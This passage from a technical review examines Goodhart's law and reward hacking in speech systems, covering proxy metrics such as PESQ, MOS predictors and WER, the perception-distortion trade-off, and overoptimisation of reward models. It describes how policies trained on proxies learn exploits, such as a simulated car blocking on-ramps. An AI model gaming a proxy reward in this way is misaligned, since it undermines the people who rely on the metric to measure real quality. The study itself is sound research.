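A measure can also rise and then fall without any curvature. The average reward of a policy is linear in the probabilities of its outputs, but probabilities can't go below zero, so the set of possible policies has flat boundaries. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that training that follows the proxy eventually meets a boundary and has to move along it. The true reward starts to fall if its angle to the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the boundary's perpendicular. For example, if the true reward is b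 = (1, 1), its angle to the proxy a is 45°. If the perpendicular lies at 30° to a, on the same side as b, each unit of movement along the boundary raises the proxy by 0.5 and lowers the true reward by 0.37.

### Why a good correlation can break

Engineers trust a metric because its scores have correlated with listeners' ratings. That correlation is an average over the clips that existed when somebody collected the ratings, so outputs that were rare among those clips hardly affect it. Here is an invented noise remover with three possible outputs:

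| Output | Starting probability | Metric | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise left in | 0.80 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Clean speech | 0.19 | 3.0 | 4 |
| Strange artefact | 0.01 | 3.5 | 1 |

Over the starting policy's outputs, the metric and the ratings have a correlation of 0.90, which most people would call excellent. Now train on the metric with a KL penalty of weight β. The best policy under this objective multiplies each starting probability by exp(metric/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Lowering β lets it move further from the start:

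| β | Distance from start (√KL) | Average metric | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 1.81 | 2.37 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 2.33 | 2.94 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 2.82 | 3.37 |
| 0.25 | 1.35 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 3.44 | 1.34 |

Training raises the metric throughout. At first, it mostly replaces noisy output with clean speech, and listeners are happier. Later, it replaces clean speech with the artefact, which makes up 89% of the output at β = 0.1.

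When optimising a stand-in measure makes it unreliable, the effect is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who warned in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so choosing high scores also selects for lucky noise. DNSMOS correlated at 0.82 with ratings of single clips. If all of its error were independent, normally distributed noise, a clip that scored 0.3 above average would be only 0.2 better on average, since 0.82² is 0.67. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact metric. It is fairly mild, because under these assumptions the expected rating still rises with the score.

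Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation reaches outputs for which the earlier relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Quality-Net, the network that imitated PESQ, failed in this way as the noise remover changed. The relationship can also change in the world itself. For example, removing more sound improves a recording only until speech is all that is left.

Causal Goodhart applies when a metric correlates with the goal for some reason other than affecting it. For example, existing synthesisers with low WER might also sound natural because better training recordings improve both. Rewarding low WER doesn't change the recordings, and the policy may lower WER just by exaggerating pronunciation.

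Adversarial Goodhart occurs only when another party has its own aims. For instance, if a competition ranks noise-removal systems by PESQ, entrants have a reason to tune their systems for PESQ even if the output sounds worse to listeners.

If regressional error, the first mechanism, acted alone, listeners' ratings would rise more slowly than the metric but keep rising. A fall in ratings during training would therefore rule it out as the whole explanation. The assumption of independent noise is also doubtful for MOS predictors, because a given network makes the same mistake each time it scores the same clip, and a policy can learn to repeat whatever triggers the mistake.

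The size of the largest errors matters too. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the effect of over-optimising a metric depends on the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between metric and goal. Over-optimising is useless for the goal under their weak version of the law and harmful under the strong version, and long tails make harm more likely. A MOS predictor and a listener both use a scale from 1 to 5, so their discrepancy can't exceed 4 points, but a discrepancy of 2.5 was enough to ruin the invented noise remover.

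### The perception-distortion trade-off

For signal error there is a more specific result. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, consider systems that restore a damaged signal, and assume that the damage has destroyed information, so that no system can always recover the original. Distortion is the average difference between the restored signal and its own original. Perceptual quality is something else, namely how closely the restored signals as a group resemble natural ones. They measure it by a divergence d between the two distributions. An ideal judge who has to say whether a signal is natural or restored succeeds with probability

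½ + ½ · (total variation distance between the distributions)

which is ½, a coin toss, when the distributions match.

A small example shows why minimising mean squared error (MSE) conflicts with matching the distribution of clean speech. Suppose noise has drowned out one audio sample whose clean value was equally likely to be +1 or −1. The output with the lowest MSE is 0, which gives a squared error of 1 either way, but 0 never occurs in the clean signal. Picking +1 or −1 at random gives exactly the right distribution, but the squared error is 0 half the time and 4 the other half, an average of 2. In a real recording, a network trained on MSE averages over all the consonants the noise could be hiding, and the average of several crisp consonants can sound dull and blurred.

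Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the smallest divergence that any system can reach while keeping its average distortion at or below D:

P(D) = min d(p_clean, p_restored), subject to average distortion ≤ D

They prove that P(D) never increases as D grows, and that it is convex for most common divergences. When a system on this boundary lowers its distortion, its perceptual quality therefore stays the same or gets worse. Where the curve is convex, quality falls fastest when distortion is already low. The theorem holds for every distortion measure. For squared error, they also prove that perfect perceptual quality requires at most twice the minimum error, an increase of 3 decibels. Drawing at random from the possible originals, in proportion to their probability, achieves this, as in the example.

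Distortion scores and perceptual quality can improve together until an algorithm nears the boundary where improving one worsens the other. Blau and Michaeli compared 16 algorithms that enlarge images fourfold, plotting perceptual quality against each of six distortion measures. In every plot, no algorithm combined low distortion with high perceptual quality. The algorithms closest to that combination had one or the other, while among those further away the two improved together. A correlation measured on mediocre systems can therefore reverse among the best ones.

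The proof is not specific to images. Noise removal and speech coding both lose information, and SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI all compare the output with its clean original, so all three count as distortion measures, even though PESQ models hearing. For coding, *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes an extended version that adds bit rate to the trade-off between distortion and perception. WER measures only the words, so many outputs can tie for the best score. For measures with such ties, Blau and Michaeli prove that at least one of the optimal systems has an unnatural distribution of outputs. An example would be a system that gets every word right in a flat, robotic voice.

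The link between perceptual quality, as the theorem defines it, and a mean opinion score (MOS) is weaker. A system that made every speaker sound like the same pleasant narrator might get high ratings, even though its output would be nothing like the natural range of voices. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out lowering signal error and raising MOS together. An experiment can test whether present systems are close enough to the theorem's boundary for the conflict to appear, for example by rewarding lower signal error and recording all other measures. The factor of two gives another check. If a noise remover's output is indistinguishable from clean speech but has more than twice the squared error of the best MSE-trained system, some other system could sound as good with less error.

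### When no proxy is completely safe

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy could be safe however training proceeds. They compare the average proxy reward J₁ with the average true reward J₂. The pair is hackable if the set of possible policies contains two, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

so that moving from π to π′ improves the proxy and worsens the true reward. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. In their example a robot cleans a house with three equally important rooms. A reward for cleaning two of them is unhackable. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen.

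The robot either cleans each room or doesn't, so it has only eight policies, but the main theorem covers policies with adjustable probabilities. If the policy set has any volume, meaning that every probability can vary a little independently, two unhackable rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them is constant. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't help, because that set has volume too. Useful unhackable proxies exist for finite policy sets, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the original statement of this result needed an extra condition to exclude a degenerate case.

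The angle between the two measures' gradients explains the theorem. If the gradients are a = (1, 0) and b = (1, 1), a step along a improves both measures, but a step along (1, −2) raises the first by 1 and lowers the second by 1. Such a direction exists whenever the two gradients aren't parallel. This argument about directions matters for speech because the theorem, read strictly, doesn't cover a neural network. A network has far fewer parameters than there are possible recordings or transcripts, so it can't vary every probability independently. But the argument also holds in the space of the network's parameters.

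No speech metric ranks systems exactly as listeners do, so all of them are hackable in this sense. De Oliveira and colleagues' noise remover is a real example for PESQ. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, because it counts any pair of policies, including ones that training would never visit. They stress that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that the definition does not determine whether the trained policy is good or bad. The theorem therefore makes no testable prediction about a particular training run.

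### How far training can go

To predict where optimising a proxy starts to do damage, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained language models against reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people prefer. Human judgements were too expensive for the many measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its choices and used them as proxies.

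They measured distance from the starting policy as d = √KL. For reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score followed

R(d) = d (α − β log d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β isn't the penalty weight). For best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the formula was d (α − β d). Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the reinforcement learning peak at d = exp(α/β − 1), and the whole gain has gone at 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early: it kept the policy closer to the start but gave no better gold score at a given distance, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

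Later work has extended the curve and also shown its limits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out the role of the data. If M is the number of comparisons the proxy learned from and K is the KL distance allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

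√min(log M, K)

Allowing a distance much beyond log M brings no further benefit and risks over-optimisation. More data helps only slowly, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by 40%. In their experiments, growth with √log M fitted the results for the smallest proxy closely, with an R² of 0.992, but log M did almost as well at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. They tested best-of-n and an idealised form of reinforcement learning, with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of people, so the law has not yet been tested with real listeners or readers and a trained policy.

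Other recent papers give reasons not to expect the same shape everywhere. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant is always wrong yet ranks every output correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The damage also doesn't depend only on how far the policy moves from its starting point, because a small move can be enough to reach a nearby exploit. Training can also go badly without any reward hacking. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output with a middling proxy reward can stall a policy for a long time, even though a better output has a higher reward.

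MOS predictors resemble these proxies because they are also networks trained on a limited number of judgements, though the judgements are ratings rather than comparisons. PESQ and WER are fixed procedures, so the law about data doesn't directly apply to them. Plotting listeners' ratings against √KL over a long run can still test the curve on any speech metric. If listeners' ratings didn't peak later or higher when the predictor was trained on more data, that would count against applying the result to speech. Ratings that are still rising when training stops would prove little, because the peak may come later.

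### What a correlation does guarantee

A proxy's correlation with the true reward is useful if the policy stays close to the behaviour on which the correlation was measured. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy as a reward whose correlation r with the true reward is positive over the behaviour of a base policy. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below the base policy's. This definition is more lenient than that of Skalse and colleagues, because a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking if it is no worse than the base policy's. In one of the paper's simulations, a few self-driving cars are rewarded for the average speed of traffic, which normally goes with short journeys. They learn to block the on-ramps, so cars on the motorway move freely while those on the ramps wait indefinitely.

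They prove a lower bound on the improvement in the true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

Each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence is how many times more likely each output has become, averaged over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. For the invented noise remover, r² is 0.81. At β = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.42 rating points, and the actual gain is 0.57. At β = 0.1, the bound allows a loss of up to 1.07, and the actual loss is 1.03.

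The bound is a reason to penalise χ² instead of KL. A policy that always produced the artefact would have a KL divergence of 4.6 but a χ² divergence of 99, because χ² grows with the probability ratio and KL only with its logarithm. In the traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues measured a true reward of −2,280 for the base policy, about −57,400 after training without a penalty and −1,150 with the best χ² penalty. For a language model, the choice between KL and χ² mattered much less. Its score was 16.37 at the start, 9.16 after training without a penalty, 16.81 with KL and 16.94 with χ², and the KL runs varied by about 0.27. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends this idea by training against a set of plausible proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

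Two problems limit the guarantee in speech. First, published correlations usually come from clips made by many different systems, but the theorem requires r for the outputs of the one system about to be trained. Second, if an engineer has listeners rate a sample of those outputs, the sample may miss the ones that matter. With 100 clips from the invented noise remover, the chance that none contains the artefact is more than one in three. In that case, the measured correlation would be 1, and the formula would set the penalty to zero.

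The other obstacle is the length of the output, because changes in token probability multiply. If each of 250 audio tokens becomes 1% more likely, the whole output becomes 12 times as likely. If that ratio is typical of the new policy's outputs, χ² is about 11, and with r = 0.82 the metric must rise by 1.9 standard deviations before the bound guarantees any improvement for listeners.

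## An experiment that rewarded signal error and measured everything else

Training a system to lower its signal error can improve, worsen or leave unchanged the measures it isn't rewarded for, depending on the angle between each measure's gradient and the error's. All three outcomes occurred in an early experiment at Microsoft. In *Reinforcement Learning To Adapt Speech Enhancement to Instantaneous Input Signal Quality*, Fakoor, He and colleagues (2017) rewarded a noise-removal system only for low squared error, then measured it in six ways, including WER and PESQ. Nobody listened to the output, so the experiment does not directly test the perception-distortion trade-off.

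### A network that adjusts a noise suppressor

The noise suppressor was a classical algorithm, designed by hand from statistical assumptions about speech and noise. *A Causal Speech Enhancement Approach Combining Data-driven Learning and Suppression Rule Estimation* (Mirsamadi and Tashev, 2017) explains how such algorithms work. The suppressor estimates the probability that speech is present in each frequency band of each short frame of audio. When speech is unlikely, it updates a running average of the noise level. It then compares the incoming sound with that average and multiplies the band by a gain, which is low where noise seems to dominate.

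A suppressor like this has many adjustable settings, such as energy thresholds, and no single combination works well at every noise level. Fakoor and colleagues used a small recurrent network, which retains information from one frame to the next, to adjust the settings while the audio plays. Every 16 milliseconds, the network receives a noisy frame and can raise or lower a setting by a fixed step or leave it unchanged. The policy is a probability distribution over these adjustments, and the suppressor is a black box.

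They trained the network with REINFORCE. The reward for frame t was

r_t = −‖g_t − ĝ_t‖²

where g_t is the clean frame and ĝ_t is the suppressor's output, and they rescaled it to lie between −1 and 1. Each frame has its own reward, so credit is easier to assign than with one PESQ score for a whole clip. They trained one version without a baseline and another with one.

The recordings were studio-quality versions of real queries to Cortana, Microsoft's voice assistant, with 7,500 for training, 1,500 for validation and 1,500 for testing. Fakoor and colleagues added room echo and noise from 25 real environments, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) from 0 to 30 decibels. They measured word error rates with a production-level recogniser. Its acoustic model had been trained on separate data with similar statistics and was not retrained on the suppressor's output.

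The baseline was the same suppressor with fixed settings. A numerical solver had chosen those settings once, on the training data, to optimise an equally weighted combination of all six metrics.

### What happened to the six metrics

Log spectral distance (LSD) compares the output's spectrum with the clean signal's on a logarithmic scale, and sentence error rate is the share of queries with at least one wrong word. Lower is better for both.

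| System | SNR (dB) | LSD | MSE | WER (%) | Sentence errors (%) | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated noisy audio | 15.18 | 23.07 | 0.04399 | 15.40 | 25.07 | 2.26 |
| Fixed settings | 18.82 | 22.24 | 0.03985 | 14.77 | 25.93 | 2.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, no baseline | 26.16 | 21.48 | 0.03749 | 17.38 | 31.87 | 2.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, with baseline | 26.68 | 21.12 | 0.03756 | 18.97 | 32.73 | 2.38 |
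| Clean audio | 57.31 | 1.01 | 0 | 2.19 | 7.40 | 4.48 |

Reinforcement learning improved all three signal measures and left PESQ unchanged. Fakoor and colleagues write that WER, sentence errors and PESQ "do not show improvement", but this understates the change in WER, which rose from 14.77% to 17.38% in one version and 18.97% in the other. Both are above the 15.4% for untreated audio, so Cortana users would have had fewer word errors without noise removal.

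The increase is too large to attribute to the choice of test queries. The recogniser made at least one mistake in 389 of the 1,500 queries with fixed settings, and in 478 and 491 with reinforcement learning. Even the smaller increase is about 3.6 standard errors. Repeating the training might still have given different results, and the paper reports no repeated runs.

The two trained versions differ by only 0.2% in MSE but by 1.6 percentage points in WER. An engineer who looked only at the reward would therefore have had no reason to prefer the version with fewer recognition errors.

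The headline gains that Fakoor and colleagues report, 42% in SNR and 16% in MSE, also need correcting. The 42% is the increase from 18.82 to 26.68 decibels, but decibels are logarithmic, so a percentage of them means little. The gain of 7.86 decibels means the ratio of speech to noise energy rose about sixfold. In the table, MSE is 6% lower than with the fixed settings and 15% lower than for the untreated audio, so neither comparison gives the reported 16%.

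SNR improved substantially while MSE barely changed. The two were evidently calculated separately, because clean audio has an MSE of zero but not an infinite SNR. *Constrained Convolutional-Recurrent Networks to Improve Speech Quality with Low Impact on Recognition Accuracy* (Fakoor, He and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up on the same recordings, reports a signal-to-distortion ratio of −0.67 decibels for the untreated audio. The total error therefore had slightly more energy than the speech, although the background noise was about 15 decibels weaker than the speech. Much of the error probably came from room echo or timing differences, which a noise suppressor can do little to correct.

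The comparison with the fixed settings is also unequal. The solver had optimised them for all six metrics, including WER and PESQ, while the network was rewarded for only one. The two approaches therefore differed in both the goal and the method of adjustment. Some of the gain in SNR may come from dropping the other metrics from the goal, and some of the harm to WER may come from changing settings every 16 milliseconds. Testing fixed settings tuned on MSE alone would have helped separate these effects, but the paper doesn't do this.

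The follow-up suggests that squared error is a more likely cause of the high WER than reinforcement learning. It used ordinary gradient training, with networks that produce the cleaned spectrum directly. Four versions of existing networks trained on MSE reached SNRs of 27 to 45 decibels, but their WERs were between 45% and 61%. The one with the lowest MSE of all had a WER of 55%. A better network design lowered WER to 22.73%, and training the network to predict the transcript as well lowered it to 21.90%. Fakoor and colleagues call this an improvement of 51.3% over existing methods, but the WER is still worse than the 15.4% for untreated audio. PESQ rose to 2.74 in the same system, so predicted quality improved while recognition got worse.

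### The reasons for leaving out WER and PESQ

In the 2017 paper, Fakoor and colleagues say that WER, sentence errors and PESQ don't directly measure signal error, and that every good signal-level substitute takes too much computation to use during training. The follow-up adds that such metrics are usually discrete and non-differentiable, and that REINFORCE is hard to apply when a network outputs continuous values.

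Most of these reasons are weak for the 2017 system, because REINFORCE needs only a score. The network's actions were discrete steps, so the difficulty with continuous outputs did not arise. Koizumi and colleagues soon used a policy gradient to train even a noise remover with continuous outputs on PESQ.

Computation is a better reason for not using these metrics as rewards, particularly WER, since a production recogniser would have to process every sampled version of a query. The solver that tuned the fixed settings already used WER and PESQ on the training data, though it presumably needed far fewer evaluations than reinforcement learning would. Still, a few WER checks during training could have shown the damage early. A reward for the whole query would also have brought back the credit-assignment problem, because one score would cover more than 4,500 frames of adjustments.

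### Why less noise can mean more recognition errors

Squared error counts energy, and some of the sounds that distinguish words have very little. Suppose that in one frequency band a faint "s" has energy 0.1 and the noise has energy 1. If the suppressor multiplies the band by a gain G, and speech and noise are uncorrelated, the expected squared error is

(1 − G)² × 0.1 + G² × 1

Leaving the band alone (G = 1) gives an error of 1, silencing it completely gives 0.1, and the best gain, 0.09, gives 0.091. A reward based on squared error therefore strongly favours near-silence and barely distinguishes between keeping a trace of the "s" and removing it entirely. A recogniser trained on noisy speech might have identified the "s" in the original recording.

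A noise remover works only from the recording, so its output can't contain more information about the words than the recording does. It can make that information easier to use, which helps a recogniser that performs poorly on noisy speech. But it can also lose some of the information or add sounds the recogniser wasn't trained on. Mirsamadi and Tashev heard this kind of damage when they tested one of their networks on unfamiliar noise. The network left almost no audible noise but distorted the speech so badly that the overall quality was close to that of the noisy original.

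Iwamoto, Ochiai and colleagues (2022), in *How Bad Are Artifacts?*, separated leftover noise from the distortion that processing adds. They knew the exact speech and noise in each test recording, so they could split a noise remover's output into three parts:

output = speech + leftover noise + artefacts

The leftover noise is whatever error can be built from scaled and slightly delayed copies of the original speech and noise. Artefacts are the rest of the error. Iwamoto and colleagues made each kind of error louder or quieter and ran the recogniser again. Turning down the artefacts lowered WER a great deal, while turning down the leftover noise made much less difference. They suggest this is because the recogniser's training data contained plenty of noise but few artefacts.

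*Rethinking Processing Distortions* (Ochiai, Iwamoto and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, tested two ways of reducing artefacts. One mixes some of the noisy recording back into the output, and the other gives artefacts extra weight in the training loss. SAR is the signal-to-artefact ratio, and higher is better.

| Audio | SNR (dB) | SAR (dB) | STOI | PESQ | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.2 | – | 0.73 | 1.21 | 15.9 |
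| Noise remover trained on SNR | 17.7 | 11.6 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 16.6 |
| The same, with 40% noisy recording mixed in | 6.8 | 16.7 | 0.83 | 1.53 | 13.0 |
| Noise remover trained with extra weight on artefacts | 13.1 | 16.7 | 0.84 | 1.94 | 13.0 |

Both remedies lowered SNR, STOI and PESQ but still reduced recognition errors. They reached the same SAR and WER, even though their SNRs differed by more than 6 decibels. WER on real recordings was 28.7% without processing, 31.7% after the noise remover trained on SNR, and 22.5% and 22.3% with the two remedies.

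How much artefacts harm recognition depends on how the recogniser was trained. When Ochiai and colleagues trained a recogniser on the output of the SNR-trained noise remover, its WER on that output was 12.9% instead of 16.6%. But the same recogniser had a WER of 22.8% on output from a noise remover with a different design, and 30.5% on untreated audio.

This is a plausible explanation for the Microsoft result, because the Cortana recogniser had not been trained on the suppressor's output either, but it is an inference because the 2017 paper did not measure artefacts. The follow-up measured them, and the five networks with a SAR below 1.7 decibels had WERs of 45% or more, while the three above 2.1 decibels had WERs of 22% to 24%. PESQ separates the same two groups, so this result only weakly supports artefacts as the cause.

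### Tests on current recognisers

Recent recognisers have learned from far more noisy speech than the one in the Microsoft study, but noise removal often still makes them less accurate. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025), a report from the health company EkaCare, tested four recognisers on 500 mock medical consultations with various kinds of added noise. The noise remover was MetricGAN+, a successor to MetricGAN. It raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recogniser and condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. With background noise 10 decibels below the speech, it raised the error rate of OpenAI's Whisper from 8.8% to 25.8%.

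Islam, Nahar and Hamid (2026), in *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR*, found the same with SAM-Audio, a large general-purpose model for separating sounds. It brought English recordings 3.7 decibels closer to the clean originals, yet WER rose for all five sizes of Whisper in both English and Bengali. Several WERs were above 100% before any noise removal, including 119% for the largest Whisper on English, so something was probably wrong with those transcriptions. The smaller "base" version worked normally on English, and its WER rose from 10.5% to 21.7% after separation.

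These tests each used a single noise remover, but *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (Huo, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) compared six. All six improved SI-SDR, PESQ and STOI, but only one lowered Whisper's WER, from 6.54% to 6.05%. The others raised it to between 6.78% and 12.09%.

Noise removal can help even a strong recogniser when the recordings resemble the noise remover's training data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Intelligibility-Guided Observation Addition for Noisy ASR*, tested one noise remover on a matched test set and on real recordings from buses, cafés and streets:

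| Recogniser | Matched test set: WER before and after (%) | Real recordings: WER before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 3.12 → 2.34 | 6.48 → 15.75 |
| Parakeet | 2.18 → 1.52 | 6.22 → 14.72 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 11.39 → 8.09 | 42.24 → 30.91 |

Whisper and Parakeet already cope well with noise, and processing the real recordings more than doubled their errors. The weaker wav2vec 2.0 improved in both settings because it had more to gain from less noisy audio. Mixing the original and processed recordings in proportion to the recogniser's confidence in each lowered Whisper's WER on the real recordings to 5.86%, below its WER on the unprocessed versions.

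The strength of the noise removal also matters, and the best setting can differ between recognisers. Huo and colleagues raised a noise remover's gains to a power between 0 (no change to the audio) and 1 (full strength). Whisper did best at 0.25, which cut its WER from 6.44% to 5.57%, but at full strength its WER was back up to 6.46%. wav2vec 2.0 did best at 0.85, which cut its WER from 17.13% to 10.20%.

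Some results favour noise removal more clearly. *Towards Decoupling Frontend Enhancement and Backend Recognition in Monaural Robust ASR* (2024) describes a strong noise remover in front of a recogniser trained only on clean speech. The pair reached a WER of 4.44% on real recordings from CHiME-4, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, compared with 6.48% for Whisper on untreated audio. However, the recogniser had an advantage because it was trained on readings from the Wall Street Journal, the source of the benchmark's sentences. *Objective and Subjective Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Speech Enhancement for Dysarthric Speech* (2025) found that noise removal can help Whisper as released to recognise people with speech impairments, but generally adds nothing once Whisper has been trained on such speech.

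Noise removal can also make speech harder for people to understand. De Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann (2026), in *Too Good to Be True*, asked 20 people to transcribe noisy recordings and the output of five noise removers. The listeners got 85.6% of the words right in the untreated audio and between 69.0% and 81.2% after noise removal. Parakeet and all four versions of Whisper also did worse on all five outputs, while QuartzNet, an older and smaller recogniser, did better on every one. ESTOI, a metric meant to predict how much people understand, rose from 56% to between 71% and 74%. The noise remover whose output people understood least had the highest score from SCOREQ, a MOS predictor.

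## Rewarding recognition accuracy in recognisers, noise removal and speech coding

When Fakoor and colleagues rewarded low signal error, WER rose. An obvious alternative is to reward recognition accuracy itself, which researchers have tried with recognisers, noise removers and a speech codec. Recognisers are the simplest case because they output text, which can be scored without a second system.

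### Expected word errors

Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017), in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-Based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, worked on a Google voice-search recogniser that writes its transcript one character at a time. In place of the usual −ln p loss, known as cross-entropy, they minimised the expected number of word errors:

L(x) = Σ_y P(y|x) W(y, y*)

Here y* is the correct text, P(y|x) is the probability the recogniser gives to transcript y for recording x, and W is the number of word errors in y. With −W as the reward, lowering this loss is the same as raising a policy's expected reward. The sum runs over every possible transcript, so they compared two approximations.

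The sampling estimator is a policy gradient: it draws N transcripts at random and uses their average number of errors as the baseline. The N-best estimator uses beam search, the standard way to find a likely transcript, which extends several partial transcripts at once and keeps only the most probable. It takes the N best results and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With y_i for the transcripts on the list, P̂ for their rescaled probabilities and W̄ for their average number of errors, the loss is

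Σ_i P̂(y_i|x) [ W(y_i, y*) − W̄ ]

Prabhavalkar and colleagues added cross-entropy to both losses with a small weight (0.01 in the final systems) and found this important for stable training. They also started from a recogniser already trained on cross-entropy, because the word-error loss gives the network no direct example of the correct text.

On recordings held out from training, the sampling estimator cut the expected number of word errors by about half. But the WER of the transcripts that beam search produced got worse. The expected number of errors is an average over everything the recogniser might output, while a deployed recogniser outputs one transcript, roughly the most likely one. An invented example shows how these can move apart:

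| Transcript | Word errors | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| please shut the door | 0 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| please shut the drawer | 1 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Various garbled transcripts | 4 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Expected word errors | | 1.35 | 0.70 |

Expected errors fall by almost half because the garbled transcripts have nearly disappeared. But the most likely transcript used to be correct and now contains an error, so the WER of the output rises from 0 to 0.25.

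Sampling can encourage this kind of change. The average before training is 1.35 errors, so the "drawer" transcript is better than average and training makes it more likely. An N-best list of two would contain only "door" and "drawer", with an average of 0.47 errors, so "drawer" would be worse than average and training would make it less likely. Prabhavalkar and colleagues offer a similar explanation as a hypothesis, that beam search concentrates on the most probable continuations while sampling also covers improbable ones. They note that sampling had worked better for an earlier group with a different type of recogniser.

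N-best training lowered WER by about a tenth on the held-out recordings, and lists of four transcripts worked about as well as longer ones. On a separate test set of 14,800 utterances, WER fell from 8.1% to 7.5%, matching a strong traditional recogniser with an expert-made pronunciation dictionary. A second version, which can use later sounds to interpret earlier ones, improved from 7.2% to 6.9%.

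### GRPO for recognisers

Minimum word-error training rewards a recogniser for a low word error rate (WER). *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap* (Novosad, 2026) writes it as REINFORCE with −WER as the reward, and *Fun-ASR Technical Report* (An, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that GRPO becomes similar to it when the reward is based on WER. GRPO is therefore less new for recognisers than for other speech systems. The recognisers have changed more than the training method, since many now generate transcripts with a large language model.

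Shivakumar, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Speech Recognition*, trained two such recognisers at Amazon, with language models of 2 and 8 billion parameters. On test recordings from the same collections as the training data, the results were mixed. The larger recogniser's WER fell from 25.5% to 21.4% on varied English speech and from 9.7% to 9.0% on European Parliament speeches, but rose slightly on audiobooks, from 4.87% to 4.95%. The improvement was far larger on recordings of meetings, which neither recogniser had encountered in training:

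| Recogniser | Insertions (%) | Deletions (%) | Substitutions (%) | WER (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion, before GRPO | 38.4 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 56.0 |
| 2 billion, after GRPO | 2.8 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| 8 billion, before GRPO | 82.0 | 10.5 | 7.7 | 100.3 |
| 8 billion, after GRPO | 4.6 | 11.6 | 6.0 | 22.2 |

Nearly all of the gain came from fewer insertions, while deletions rose slightly. When a language model can't interpret the audio, it may hallucinate, producing plausible text that nobody spoke. Cross-entropy training does little to prevent this because it supplies the correct preceding words at every step. Reinforcement learning scores complete transcripts that the recogniser generated itself, so every invented word lowers the reward.

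Hallucinations also complicate the reward. Whisper sometimes repeats a phrase many times, and de Oliveira and colleagues found clips with a WER above 21. Suppose four sampled transcripts have WERs of 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 21. GRPO hardly distinguishes the perfect transcript from the two with a WER of 0.25, giving them advantages of 0.60 and 0.57. An and colleagues use 1 − WER, clipped to between 0 and 1, which would make these advantages 1.00 and 0.33. But clipping treats all transcripts with a WER above 1 as equally bad. *NIM4-ASR* (2026) describes a reward based on CER that needs no clipping and still ranks the very bad transcripts.

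The improvement was smaller when An and colleagues trained Fun-ASR, a production recogniser. Average WER fell from 8.78% to 8.42% on complete recordings and from 10.05% to 9.13% in live transcription. They also rewarded the recogniser for getting keywords right and penalised hallucinations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding lower WER. Rewarding only the share of spoken keywords that appear in the transcript tended to increase insertions, since a recogniser can raise that share by writing keywords nobody said. They therefore rewarded keyword accuracy as well.

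*When Synthetic Speech Is All You Have* (2026) compares several rewards for one recogniser. Rewarding WER gave the lowest WER, 16.77%, which the paper takes as support for optimising the target metric directly. The CER results fit that principle less well, because rewarding CER alone gave a CER of 11.97%, worse than the 11.63% from rewarding WER. The CER reward increased insertions, and adding a penalty for transcripts of the wrong length brought CER down to 11.02%.

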